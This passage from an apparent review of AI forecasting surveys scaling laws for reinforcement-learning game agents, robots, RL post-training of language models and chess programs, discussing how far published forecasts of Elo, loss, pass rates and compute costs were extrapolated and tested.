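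The differences in scale were much larger. Dota 2 and the simplest version of the digit task had similar exponents, but a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to use compute efficiently. Between small images and language, the difference is only about twentyfold. A forecaster who applied the law from one task to another could therefore get the trend right but the amount of compute wrong by three orders of magnitude. If compute grows fourfold a year, it takes about five and a half years to grow 2,000-fold. Hilton and colleagues point out that this matters for Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" method, which uses such laws to estimate the compute needed to train a model as large as the human brain.

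Part of the difference may come from the task horizon, roughly how long an agent waits to learn whether an action was good. With a longer delay, more actions could have caused each reward, and the agent needs more experience to work out which of them did. Hilton and colleagues isolated this effect in the digit task. The agent receives the reward for each label immediately, but they set the training algorithm to spread the credit over earlier actions too, with a horizon, h, of 1 to 256 steps. The number of interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy was close to a + b·h, where a and b depend on the size of the model. Doubling a long horizon therefore nearly doubles the training required, without changing the exponent. The fit was worse at short horizons, and the digit task leaves out exploration, which most games require.

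Some games do have a measure that changes smoothly. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, an agent either gets the coin or doesn't. The ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of 0.48 in hard mode. Ten times the compute should therefore cut the ratio to about a third, say from one failure per 10 successes to one per 30. In Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo fitted the simple law well except at the highest ratings. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this family of models was approaching a limit.

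Researchers may also be able to extrapolate an uneven curve directly. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a more flexible formula to the StarPilot scores and reports that the formula extrapolated the curves accurately. This was tested on existing data rather than by making a forecast in advance.

### Elo ratings for a game with one player

A Google DeepMind study from October 2026 is the best test so far of whether a video-game agent's performance can be forecast. Zheng and colleagues used two games, StarPilot and Craftax. In Craftax, an agent explores, gathers resources and fights its way down through a series of levels. Both games generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing them.

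To get Elo ratings from a single-player game, they set aside 1,024 versions of each game and had every agent play all of them. They treated each version as a match between each pair of agents. The agent with the higher return won, and equal returns counted as a draw. They calculated the ratings from the resulting win rates and set the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero.

This makes the arbitrary choice of point values matter much less. The result of a match depends only on which agent scored more, so the ratings would be the same if StarPilot's designers had made every point worth ten, or given more for each successive enemy. *When Agents Slow Down* similarly uses Elo for open-ended tasks because a gain of ten points can mean different things at different levels of performance.

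To find good training settings, Zheng and colleagues first tried 196 combinations of learning rate, batch size and model size at each of several small budgets. They fitted power laws to the best learning rates and batch sizes, and used the fits to choose the settings for all later runs. At a budget they had not used for the fits, the predicted settings gave a mean return of 32.0 in StarPilot, compared with 32.3 for the best combination they found. In Craftax, the figures were 63.5 and 64.8.

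Next, they trained models of different sizes at five budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, ten times each with different random seeds, and estimated the best size and rating for each budget. The best size, measured in operations per frame of the game, grew with the budget C as C^0.44 in StarPilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. At 10¹⁸ operations, the predicted size was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax. Neither error mattered much, since agents of the predicted size were within 25 Elo of the best.

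The ratings followed these straight lines:

StarPilot: Elo = 241·log₁₀ C − 3,186

Craftax: Elo = 224·log₁₀ C − 1,987

An agent trained with ten times the compute should therefore get the higher score in about 80% of StarPilot levels and 78% of Craftax levels. The slopes are close to the 220 Elo implied by the exponent for Connect Four and less than half the figure for Hex. Zheng and colleagues then compared the lines with agents trained on 10 and 100 times the largest budget in the fit:

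| Game | Compute | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +40.8 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −44.5 |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +80.2 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +80.9 |

At 10¹⁹ operations, the forecasts were about 80 Elo too high in both games, a small error for a hundredfold extrapolation. An agent as strong as forecast would have beaten the real one in about 61% of levels, compared with 50% if the forecast had been perfect. On the fitted lines, gaining 80 Elo takes slightly more than twice the compute, or about seven months of growth if compute increases fourfold a year.

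The Craftax result is less reassuring than the size of the error suggests. The forecast was 44.5 Elo too low at 10¹⁸ training operations and 80.9 too high at 10¹⁹. Over that tenfold increase, the best rating rose by only 98 Elo, less than half of what the fitted line predicted, so the trend may be starting to flatten. However, Zheng and colleagues trained just one model size at 10¹⁹, and a better choice of size or settings might have brought the rating closer to the forecast. The league that produced the ratings also included the agents trained with 10¹⁸ operations, which a real forecaster wouldn't have had. This probably had little effect, but it means the ratings used for the fit weren't completely independent of the test.

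Mean return was much harder to extrapolate. In StarPilot, a straight line fitted the small agents' returns well but gave a poor forecast at 10¹⁸. In Craftax, a straight line didn't fit even the small agents' returns, and the forecast was far off. Zheng and colleagues used the same simple form for return as for Elo, so a more flexible curve might have done better.

The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark, beating the previous published record of 20.6%. It played 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the previous record holder. Nobody could have predicted from its forecast Elo rating of 2,267 that it would score 54%, or which of the game's challenges it could complete. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is not directly connected to the task. If an agent's reward were money stolen or machines taken over, people would want to know the amount, but from a rating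 they could predict only that the next agent would usually take more than the last.

### When a smaller model overtakes a larger one

Normally, the best model size only grows with compute, but Zheng and colleagues also found an exception in Craftax at low compute budgets. When they compared a smaller and a larger model, the larger one was better at 10¹⁴ operations, the smaller one was better at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger one was ahead again by 10¹⁵.

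They think the cause is a quirk in the game's design. On most levels, an agent has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next one. On the first level, the door to the dungeon below is always open, but it lies in the middle of a mountain, surrounded by stone. Fighting is easier to learn than finding a way in, so agents learn to fight first. Later they discover that entering the dungeon brings more reward, and they stop fighting on the first level.

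During this change, an agent can reuse the part of its network that it had used for fighting, so a larger network helps little. The smaller model uses less compute per frame, so it gets more practice from the same compute budget and overtakes the larger one. The agents' records are consistent with this explanation. Up to 10¹⁴ operations, the agents rarely entered the dungeon and improved mainly at fighting. At 3 × 10¹⁴, they had learned to enter it and were avoiding fights.

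Zheng and colleagues connect this to ray interference, which other researchers described in 2019. In ray interference, learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. Like AlphaZero, these agents generate their own training data, so an agent that stops fighting no longer produces the data it needs to get better at fighting.

A forecaster who had pilot runs only from around the reversal would have concluded that developers should use smaller models as their budgets grow. Zheng and colleagues left the 10¹⁴ runs out of their fits for Craftax settings for this reason, but they recognized the problem only because they had also trained larger agents. The reversal also shows that one skill can get worse while an agent's overall performance improves.

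They conclude that scaling laws may not exist for every RL environment, because the pattern depends on how the rewards interact with the learning method. They tested only one algorithm, and a different one might not show the reversal, or might show other reversals.

### Predicting the cost of a known score

The agents in the last two studies learn mostly from fresh experience, which they soon discard. Value-based methods instead store experience and use it repeatedly. They train a network to estimate the total future reward of each possible action, and the agent favours actions with high estimates. These methods are useful when experience is hard to collect, as with a real robot, but many researchers thought they scaled unpredictably.

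Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, found that much of the trouble came from poor training settings. They studied 12 simulated control tasks and varied the update ratio, u, the number of adjustments to the network for each new piece of experience. The amount of experience needed to reach a chosen return, J, followed a power law with a floor:

D_J(u) = D_min + (b/u)^α

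More adjustments reduce the experience needed, down to the minimum D_min, but take more compute. A developer can reach the same return with less experience by using more compute, or with less compute by using more experience, and the law predicts how much of one makes up for a reduction in the other. To test the law, Rybkin and colleagues held back the two update ratios that needed the most data, or the two that needed the most compute, and predicted their results from the remaining ratios. They also held back the two largest overall budgets and predicted the best update ratio for each. The predictions agreed well with the results.

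In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) added a term for model size, so that the law also predicts that larger networks need less experience. They fitted the law to update ratios from 1 to 8 and networks up to 2,048 units wide, then tested it at a ratio of 16 and a width of 4,096. Its predictions of the experience needed were off by an average of 10.0% on the combinations used for fitting, 14.9% on new ones in between and 18.0% on the larger ones. Increasing only the update ratio required an average of 26% more experience than following the law, and increasing only the model size required 11% more.

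The best training settings also depend on model size. A value-based network judges an action by the reward that followed plus its own estimate of later rewards, so it learns partly from its own estimates. In a small network, correcting the estimate for one situation tends to disturb the estimates for others, and large batches make this worse. At an update ratio of 8, the best batch size varied about fortyfold between model sizes. A developer who didn't tune the batch size could easily mistake a bad choice for a failure to scale, much as bad settings hurt the performance of the small language models of 2020.

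Neither study forecasts an agent's return. Fu and colleagues write that return can be arbitrary and uneven, "which makes designing a general law impossible". They assume that a larger budget brings a higher return but do not model how much higher, and they chose target returns that most of their well-tuned agents had already reached. An observer could use these laws to estimate how soon a known ability will become cheap, which matters if its cost keeps most people from using it, but could not use them to predict an ability that no agent has shown.

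### Learning by imitation

An agent can also learn a game by copying an expert. Researchers record what the expert saw and did, and train a network to predict each action. Loss then means almost the same thing as in a language model, with actions in place of tokens, so it might predict how well the agent plays.

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, trained imitators on eight Atari games and on NetHack, a difficult dungeon game from 1987. In each game, loss fell as a power of compute and mean return closely followed it. They described return, R, with the formula

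R = 1/(A·C^(−g) + b)

As compute grows, R approaches a ceiling of 1/b. In most of the Atari games, the best agents had already reached the expert's score, so Tuyls and colleagues tested their forecasts on NetHack. They predicted the best model sizes for 40 billion and 55 billion recorded steps, then trained models of those sizes. The loss forecast was almost exact, and the agents scored slightly higher than predicted. By the usual approximation C ≈ 6ND, the loss test used about 7 times the largest compute budget in their fits, and the two score tests used about 1.5 and 3 times that budget.

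This is one of the few cases in which researchers forecast an agent's actual score and then checked it. The forecast worked partly because they chose games that award points frequently. They caution that there is no general reason to expect game scores to rise smoothly, and a high score in NetHack doesn't necessarily mean the agent is closer to winning.

The formula also predicted that imitators in NetHack would level off well below the expert, a program called AutoAscend that follows hand-written rules. The best imitator scored 7,784 with one type of character, compared with an average of 17,274 in the recorded games. One likely reason is that AutoAscend keeps track of events from much earlier and checks what the character is carrying. When Tuyls and colleagues gave imitators a longer memory or a view of the inventory, their loss improved. The predicted ceiling therefore applies to one set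 of inputs, and changing the inputs could raise it, which the curve would not predict. Even then, a forecaster would have no reason to expect pure imitation to produce an agent much better than its expert, and in the Atari games the curves levelled off at the expert's score.

In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) used recordings of 8.6 years of human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a modern four-against-four combat game. Besides imitators, they trained world models, which predict the next image from earlier images and actions. To test their scaling law for world models, they trained one with about ten times the compute of the earlier runs. Its loss, size and amount of data agreed well with the forecast.

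That forecast was for loss, and Pearce and colleagues did not measure how well agents played. They argue that loss is a good substitute because its correlation with return was stronger than −0.94 in the games Tuyls and colleagues studied. But those were simple games with a single skilled expert, whereas the players of *Bleeding Edge* varied in skill and had different goals.

Technical choices also changed the exponents considerably, even when the game and the recordings were the same. The best size of a world model grew as C^0.49 when the researchers converted each image into 256 tokens, and as C^0.62 when they used 540. For imitators, the exponent was 0.32 with one way of feeding images into the network and 0.66 with another. A developer who used the wrong exponent would divide a large compute budget badly between model size and training data.

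### Robots

Robotics researchers mostly study how performance improves with more data, because recordings of robots at work are scarce. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) combined results from 327 papers and found that performance follows power laws in data, model size and compute, that it improves faster than performance on language tasks, and that new abilities emerge with scale. A trend across hundreds of robots and methods can show that more resources help, but it's a weak basis for forecasting how well any particular robot will perform.

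The variety of data matters as well as the amount. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that a robot's success with new objects in new places rose as a power of the number of objects and places it had trained on. When those numbers were fixed, adding demonstrations produced no clear power law. The researchers extended the power law for objects and places to forecast that a robot would need to train on 1,191 combinations of place and object to arrange a computer mouse almost perfectly in new surroundings. They had only six data points, too few to also estimate a minimum error, so the forecast assumes that errors can shrink to zero.

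Since 2026, several groups have used videos filmed from a person's point of view, which are much easier to collect than robot recordings. *EgoScale* (2026) found that a model's error in predicting human movements fell almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of the hours of video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and that real robots did better as the error fell. *HumanScale* (2026) found a less exact linear trend for errors in robot actions, from 100 to 5,000 hours.

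*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) measured how often simulated robots succeeded with up to 50,000 hours of video. In unfamiliar scenes, success rose from 49.1% with 100 hours to 62.4% with 5,000 and 73.2% with 50,000. In a harder test with random changes, the figures were 21.5%, 32.2% and 42.9%. With hours on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the first two points of each series gives forecasts of about 70% and 39% for 50,000 hours, which are close but a little low. If success in unfamiliar scenes kept rising at the average rate so far for each tenfold increase in video, it would reach 100% at about 50 million hours, so the curve must flatten before then.

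For delicate work, the required data can grow much faster. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) trained simulated robots on tasks such as putting a peg in a hole. At a fixed precision, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations. But when the researchers varied the required precision, P, the logarithm of the number of demonstrations needed rose linearly with 1/(P − c), where c is a constant for each system. As P approaches c, the data requirement grows without limit. A forecaster who knew only the power law might wrongly expect that enough data would solve the task at any precision.

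Tests on small pilot models can also wrongly suggest that more data won't help larger ones. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports a power law between the amount of training data and later performance, but only for models that are large enough. According to *Training power laws translate to robotics*, the company used over 270,000 hours of robot data and found that models below around 7 billion parameters stopped absorbing new information, while larger ones kept improving.

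### How far ahead the forecasts reached

The table compares the main forecasts. Most of them concern loss, relative strength or the best use of a budget.

| Study | Quantity predicted | Distance beyond the fit | Tested on held-out runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton and colleagues, video games | Best model size; interactions needed to reach a known return | Up to infinitely wide networks | No |
| Zheng and colleagues, StarPilot and Craftax | Elo | 10 and 100 times the compute | Yes |
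| Zheng and colleagues, same games | Best model size | 10 times the compute | Yes |
| Rybkin and colleagues, simulated control | Data and compute needed for a known return; best update ratio | Two update ratios; two largest budgets | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues, simulated control | Data needed for a known return | Twice the update ratio or network width | Yes |
| Tuyls and colleagues, NetHack | Loss | About 7 times the compute | Yes |
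| Tuyls and colleagues, NetHack | Score | About 1.5 and 3 times the compute | Yes |
| Pearce and colleagues, *Bleeding Edge* | Loss of a world model | 10 times the compute | Yes |
| *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* | Training places and objects needed for a near-perfect score | Up to 1,191 combinations | No |

Training compute for the largest language models grows fourfold per year, so a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. The agents in these studies were trained with far less compute. The biggest Craftax run used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-thousandth of what Marin used for its largest Delphi model. A company that wanted a stronger game-playing agent could therefore increase compute by several orders of magnitude in a single run, without waiting for better chips or more funding. That run would be far beyond the range of any forecast that researchers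 have tested.

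## Is reinforcement learning on top of language models predictable?

Reinforcement learning on top of language models is partly predictable. Developers can forecast the final performance of a stable training run on problems like those it trains on, but they can't yet forecast how much the same training will improve other abilities. Even these limited forecasts came late. OpenAI showed large gains from this kind of training in September 2024, but the first large public study of how it scales, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October 2025.

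The agents in the last section mostly learned their games from scratch. Here, RL starts from a language model that has already learned from text, and it improves the model's reasoning on problems with checkable answers. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions, often 16, to each problem in a batch.
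2. A program checks the final answers and gives each solution a reward, such as 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. For each problem, the program subtracts the average reward from each solution's reward.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-than-average solutions more likely and the others less likely.

If a right solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1, then 4 right solutions out of 16 give an average reward of −0.5. Subtracting that average gives each right solution a score of 1.5 and each wrong one a score of −0.5. (GRPO also rescales these scores.) If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

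### A year without a public law

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. On that year's AIME problems, o1 got 74% right with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed o1's accuracy rising smoothly, one with the compute used for RL and the other with the compute used to think about each problem. The compute axes were logarithmic but had no numbers, so outsiders could see the trend but not how much compute it took. OpenAI also said that the constraints on scaling this method "differ substantially" from those of pretraining.

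Pretraining curves could not have predicted the jump. Toby Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that RL added about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models. With the exponent of 0.178 from the Chinchilla work, 1% more compute lowers the reducible loss by less than 0.2%. A forecaster who added o1's RL compute to its pretraining compute would therefore have expected almost no change. Forecasters could still use the curves to estimate how well the next base model would predict text, but not how much RL would then add.

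In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published some details of how it trained its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1*. Later that year, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated R1's RL compute at about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. But Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had similar benchmark scores with RL compute below 1% of pretraining, partly because Nvidia had first trained it on solutions written by R1. RL compute alone was therefore a poor predictor of how capable a model was.

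Outsiders had more success forecasting the growth of compute. OpenAI had said that it trained o3, released four months after o1, with ten times as much compute, which almost certainly meant RL compute. Epoch AI reasoned that such growth could last only until RL used as much compute as the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and would then slow to about fourfold a year. xAI may have reached that point as early as July 2025, since Ord notes that a chart from its launch of Grok 4 suggested RL had used as much compute as pretraining. But Epoch AI knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for reasoning training, and had only a few published charts to help it judge how performance would change.

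The first study, *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models* (July 2025), was small. It trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that the reward followed an S-shaped curve in each. But it measured progress as a fraction of the run, which doesn't show what a longer run would achieve.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, many of them at Meta, used over 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, after setting aside 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem, and the researchers recorded the average pass rate, R. They described it with this formula:

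R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used for RL, in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. Each fit applies to one model and one set of training data.

In the longest run, the fitted values were A = 64.5%, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. If the model started at 30%, it could gain at most 34.5 points. At 10,909 GPU-hours, it would have made half of that gain and would score about 47%. At 50,000 GPU-hours, (10,909/50,000)^1.70 is 0.075, so the model would have made 1/1.075, or 93%, of the gain and would score 62.1%. At 100,000 GPU-hours, it would have made 98% of the gain and would score 63.7%.

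The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued the run to 100,000. The pass rates closely followed the forecast. They made similar tests with shorter runs and with Scout, a larger Meta model. The table shows how much of the total gain each model had already made when the fitted part ended, calculated from the published values:

| Run | Ceiling | End of fitted part (GPU-hours) | Gain made by then | End of forecast (GPU-hours) | Gain made by then |
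|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard batch | 61.0% | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |
| 8 billion parameters, larger batch | 64.5% | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |
| Scout | 71.0% | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |

In each case the model had made about nine tenths of its gain before the forecast began. In the longest run, the predicted improvement over the second half was at most 3 percentage points, whatever the starting score. The test shows that once a run had started to level off, the researchers could tell where it would end up. That's useful to a developer deciding whether to keep paying for a run, but it gives little warning of a new ability. On 80 GPUs, as in their typical run, the last 50,000 GPU-hours would take about 26 days.

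### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

Early in a run, when C is much smaller than C_mid, the formula is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B

The ceiling and the midpoint now affect the result only through (A − R₀)/C_mid^B. A forecaster can double the possible gain, raise the midpoint to compensate, and get almost the same early curve. The table compares two invented runs that both start at 20% with B = 1.7. One has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of about 15,000.

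| GPU-hours | Score with a 60% ceiling | Score with a 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| 2,000 | 22.4% | 22.5% |
| 5,000 | 29.4% | 30.7% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| 50,000 | 57.6% | 90.8% |
| 100,000 | 59.2% | 96.9% |

The scores differ by about a tenth of a point at 2,000 GPU-hours, which is far too little to detect in noisy data, but by almost 38 points at 100,000 GPU-hours.

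The estimated ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, A − D/C^B, where D is a constant, to the longest run. When fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that estimate to 74%, while the S-curve gave 64.5% both times. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to data from late in the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. This is a good reason to prefer the S-curve for this kind of training, but the researchers could confirm the choice only by completing a very long run.

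In other runs, the data don't show whether scores have a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and fitted two formulas to its scores: an S-curve, which has a ceiling, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which doesn't. Both fitted the observed scores well.

### The ceiling depends on the recipe

Even a well-estimated ceiling applies only to one training recipe, as a pretraining law does. Early in their study, Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% just by calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision. In their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, they warn that longer training can't fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

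Small pilot runs can also favour the wrong recipe. Increasing the limit on each solution from 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5% but slowed early progress. The fitted curves put the model with the shorter limit at 79% of its total gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, and the model with the longer limit at only 18%. Someone who compared scores at that point would have chosen the shorter limit.

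Some recipes stop following the S-curve partway through training. The researchers' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version of DeepSeek's after 6,000. An S-curve only rises, so it can't describe a run whose performance falls. One warning sign was the share of solutions so long that the program cut them off. Runs typically became unstable once that share reached 10–15%.

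The final recipe, ScaleRL, was much more stable. Three runs gave ceilings within 1.5 points of their average, and undoing any one of its design choices changed the ceiling by no more than about 2 points. Like pretraining, RL seems to become predictable once developers find a recipe that works reliably at every scale they test. Finding one in this case took many expensive experiments.

### From small models to large ones

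A pretraining law lets a developer predict a large model from small ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, came closer to this. They used GRPO to train models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on over 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the error rate, L, on 500 similar problems and fitted

log L = −k(N)·log C + E(N), with k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

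N is the number of parameters and C is the RL compute. The slope k shows how quickly training reduces errors. If k were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the error rate by about a fifth. Larger models have steeper slopes, but the slope can't exceed K, and a model with N₀ parameters reaches half of that limit. E(N) sets the overall error level for each model size.

Tan and colleagues fitted the law to their models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The forecast agreed closely with the result, and the same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models. The forecast did extrapolate from smaller models to a larger one, though the largest was only 2.25 times the size of the next. It also mainly predicted the slope. The formula relates k, but not E, to model size, so a forecaster would still need another way to estimate the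 new model's starting level.

The law from Tan and colleagues has no ceiling short of a perfect score, which seems to contradict the S-curve. The results probably differ because Tan and colleagues trained for less time. Their runs went up to roughly 10²⁰ operations, while the longest run by Khatri and colleagues probably took at least 10²³, judging by Epoch AI's conversion for an older chip. Tan and colleagues also describe the slope as nearly constant during the phase of rapid improvement. A power law can fit that phase well and still fail to predict the later levelling off.

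Other researchers have asked how to divide the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute as the total number of solutions the model writes during training:

C = (problems per batch) × (attempts per problem) × (training steps)

Cheng and colleagues found that as the compute budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. It levelled off at about 512 on problems that the base model solved 30–60% of the time, and sooner on problems that it solved at most 6% of the time. Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32, while Cheng and colleagues tried up to 2,048.

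The hard problems were also less predictable. When Cheng and colleagues fixed the total number of solutions per step, the best number of attempts rose smoothly with longer training on the easier problems but went up and down on the hard ones. This is discouraging for early warning, which depends on predicting abilities that models still rarely show. Cheng and colleagues conclude that results depend on how the base model and the problems interact, as well as on total compute.

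*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) addresses the broader question of how to divide a roughly fixed compute budget among model size, search, learning and feedback. Such work helps developers allocate compute well, but forecasters need to know what that compute will achieve. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives the shape of the training curve from theory and notes that most published recipes are tuned to one setting and don't, on their own, predict what happens in another.

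### Gains on other problems

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called the study by Khatri and colleagues the first definitive paper on scaling RL. But he described its curves as "very far from" the power laws of pretraining in Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, published the week after the study. In his view, the curves are mainly useful for choosing which algorithm to run for longer. He pointed out that the study didn't test how different training data would change the curve, or how to choose the base model.

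Khatri and colleagues largely agree. They list laws that cover pretraining compute, model size and training data as future work. They did train one model on mathematics and code together, and its scores in both subjects followed the forecasts. They also report that a different base model, Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. So a better base model helps a great deal, but two models aren't enough to show how much it helps in general.

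A bigger problem for forecasters is that the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues found that performance on these problems correlated with performance on other tests, but they say a full account of how the gains carry over is beyond the scope of their study. But when they trained with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the test problems kept rising, so someone watching only the S-curve would have expected further gains.

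Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests, from school problems to AIME. It barely helped with programming or science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A forecaster therefore can't use a scaling law for mathematics to predict when RL will make a model better at, say, finding software vulnerabilities. They would need a developer who is already training on such problems to provide a separate curve.

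### How much compute the gains cost

Ord examines whether RL can keep improving models at a price developers can afford. He compared the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in thinking compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. This estimate fits a later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and o3, in which the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

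Early gains from RL required little extra compute overall because RL was such a small part of training. If RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that after perhaps one more tenfold increase, further gains from RL would require large increases in total training compute.

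Ord also estimated that matching one GPT generation, or about 100 times the pretraining compute, would take a millionfold increase in RL. This estimate is shakier because it assumes that 100 times the training is worth about 1,000 times the thinking, for which Ord cites Epoch AI and Jones's work on board games. But in Jones's results for Hex, each tenfold increase in training is worth about 15 times the thinking, so 100 times the training is worth only about 225 times. With that figure, RL would have to increase about 50,000-fold, which would still be far too expensive.

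Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence was too limited for strong conclusions. The charts had few points and no numbers on their compute axes, and OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of total compute. Epoch AI also cited results from Khatri and colleagues, in which ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. Better training recipes could therefore make Ord's factor of 10,000 much smaller.

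This objection is convincing about the number, but Ord's observation that RL compute could not keep growing so fast doesn't depend on the exact slope. METR's time horizons suggest that overall progress has not slowed since he wrote, but they don't separate the effect of RL from that of better pretraining, better recipes or longer thinking.

### How late the law came

The first small public fits of RL scaling curves came ten months after o1, and the first large test after thirteen. By then OpenAI had released o3 and GPT-5, and Ord estimates that the industry had increased RL compute about a millionfold from a tiny starting point. The first well-tested public curve therefore came when the period of fastest growth was nearly over.

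Lambert attributes the delay to researchers outside the large companies, who lacked both the software to run RL stably for long periods and the compute. The study by Khatri and colleagues would have cost at least $800,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, a typical cloud price for older chips.

The leading companies probably didn't wait as long. OpenAI's announcement of o1 already included a curve covering about two orders of magnitude of RL compute, and Lambert calls the companies' practice of forecasting learning curves a "poorly kept secret". Someone at OpenAI could have extended that curve to predict o3's mathematics scores before anyone outside the company knew o1 existed.

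The public law also predicts something narrower than what a forecaster wanted to know in September 2024, which was what this new kind of training would enable models to do. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues wrote that RL still lacked a guiding principle for predictable scaling, and that the studies of language models concerned quantities specific to that field, such as the pass rate on one dataset.

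## What could forecasters extrapolate for chess programs, symbolic systems and brain emulation?

Forecasters could extrapolate chess ratings decades before anyone fitted a scaling law to a neural network. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades, probably about half of it from faster computers (Grace 2013, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*). Programs that solve logic and optimization problems also have a record of measured speed-ups. For hand-built knowledge bases and brain emulation, researchers have counted inputs, such as facts entered or neurons mapped, but nobody appears to have measured how ability grows with those inputs.

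### Search speed and strength in chess

For most of their history, the best chess programs didn't learn. Programmers wrote rules for scoring a position, for example by counting the pieces, and the program searched through possible continuations for the move that led to the best score. A faster computer let the same program search further ahead and so play better.

In the 1970s, Ken Thompson measured this effect by making versions of Belle, a chess program he helped write, play each other at different search depths. Grace reports that each extra ply (one move by one player) added about 200 Elo between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. Searching one ply deeper requires a computer about six times as fast, so the gain is about 77 Elo per doubling of speed, or 257 per tenfold increase. That is close to the slopes for StarPilot and Craftax, although Thompson was measuring compute used during play, not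 training compute.

Thompson's gains shrank above 2,000 Elo, roughly the level of the best programs in 1980. A more recent experiment shows how far they can shrink. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a test of Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, in which the experimenter halved its thinking time twelve times and measured the loss at each step. Grouping the steps in threes smooths out some of the noise:

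| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 1,903 to 2,716 | 271 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 2,716 to 3,030 | 105 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 3,030 to 3,240 | 70 |
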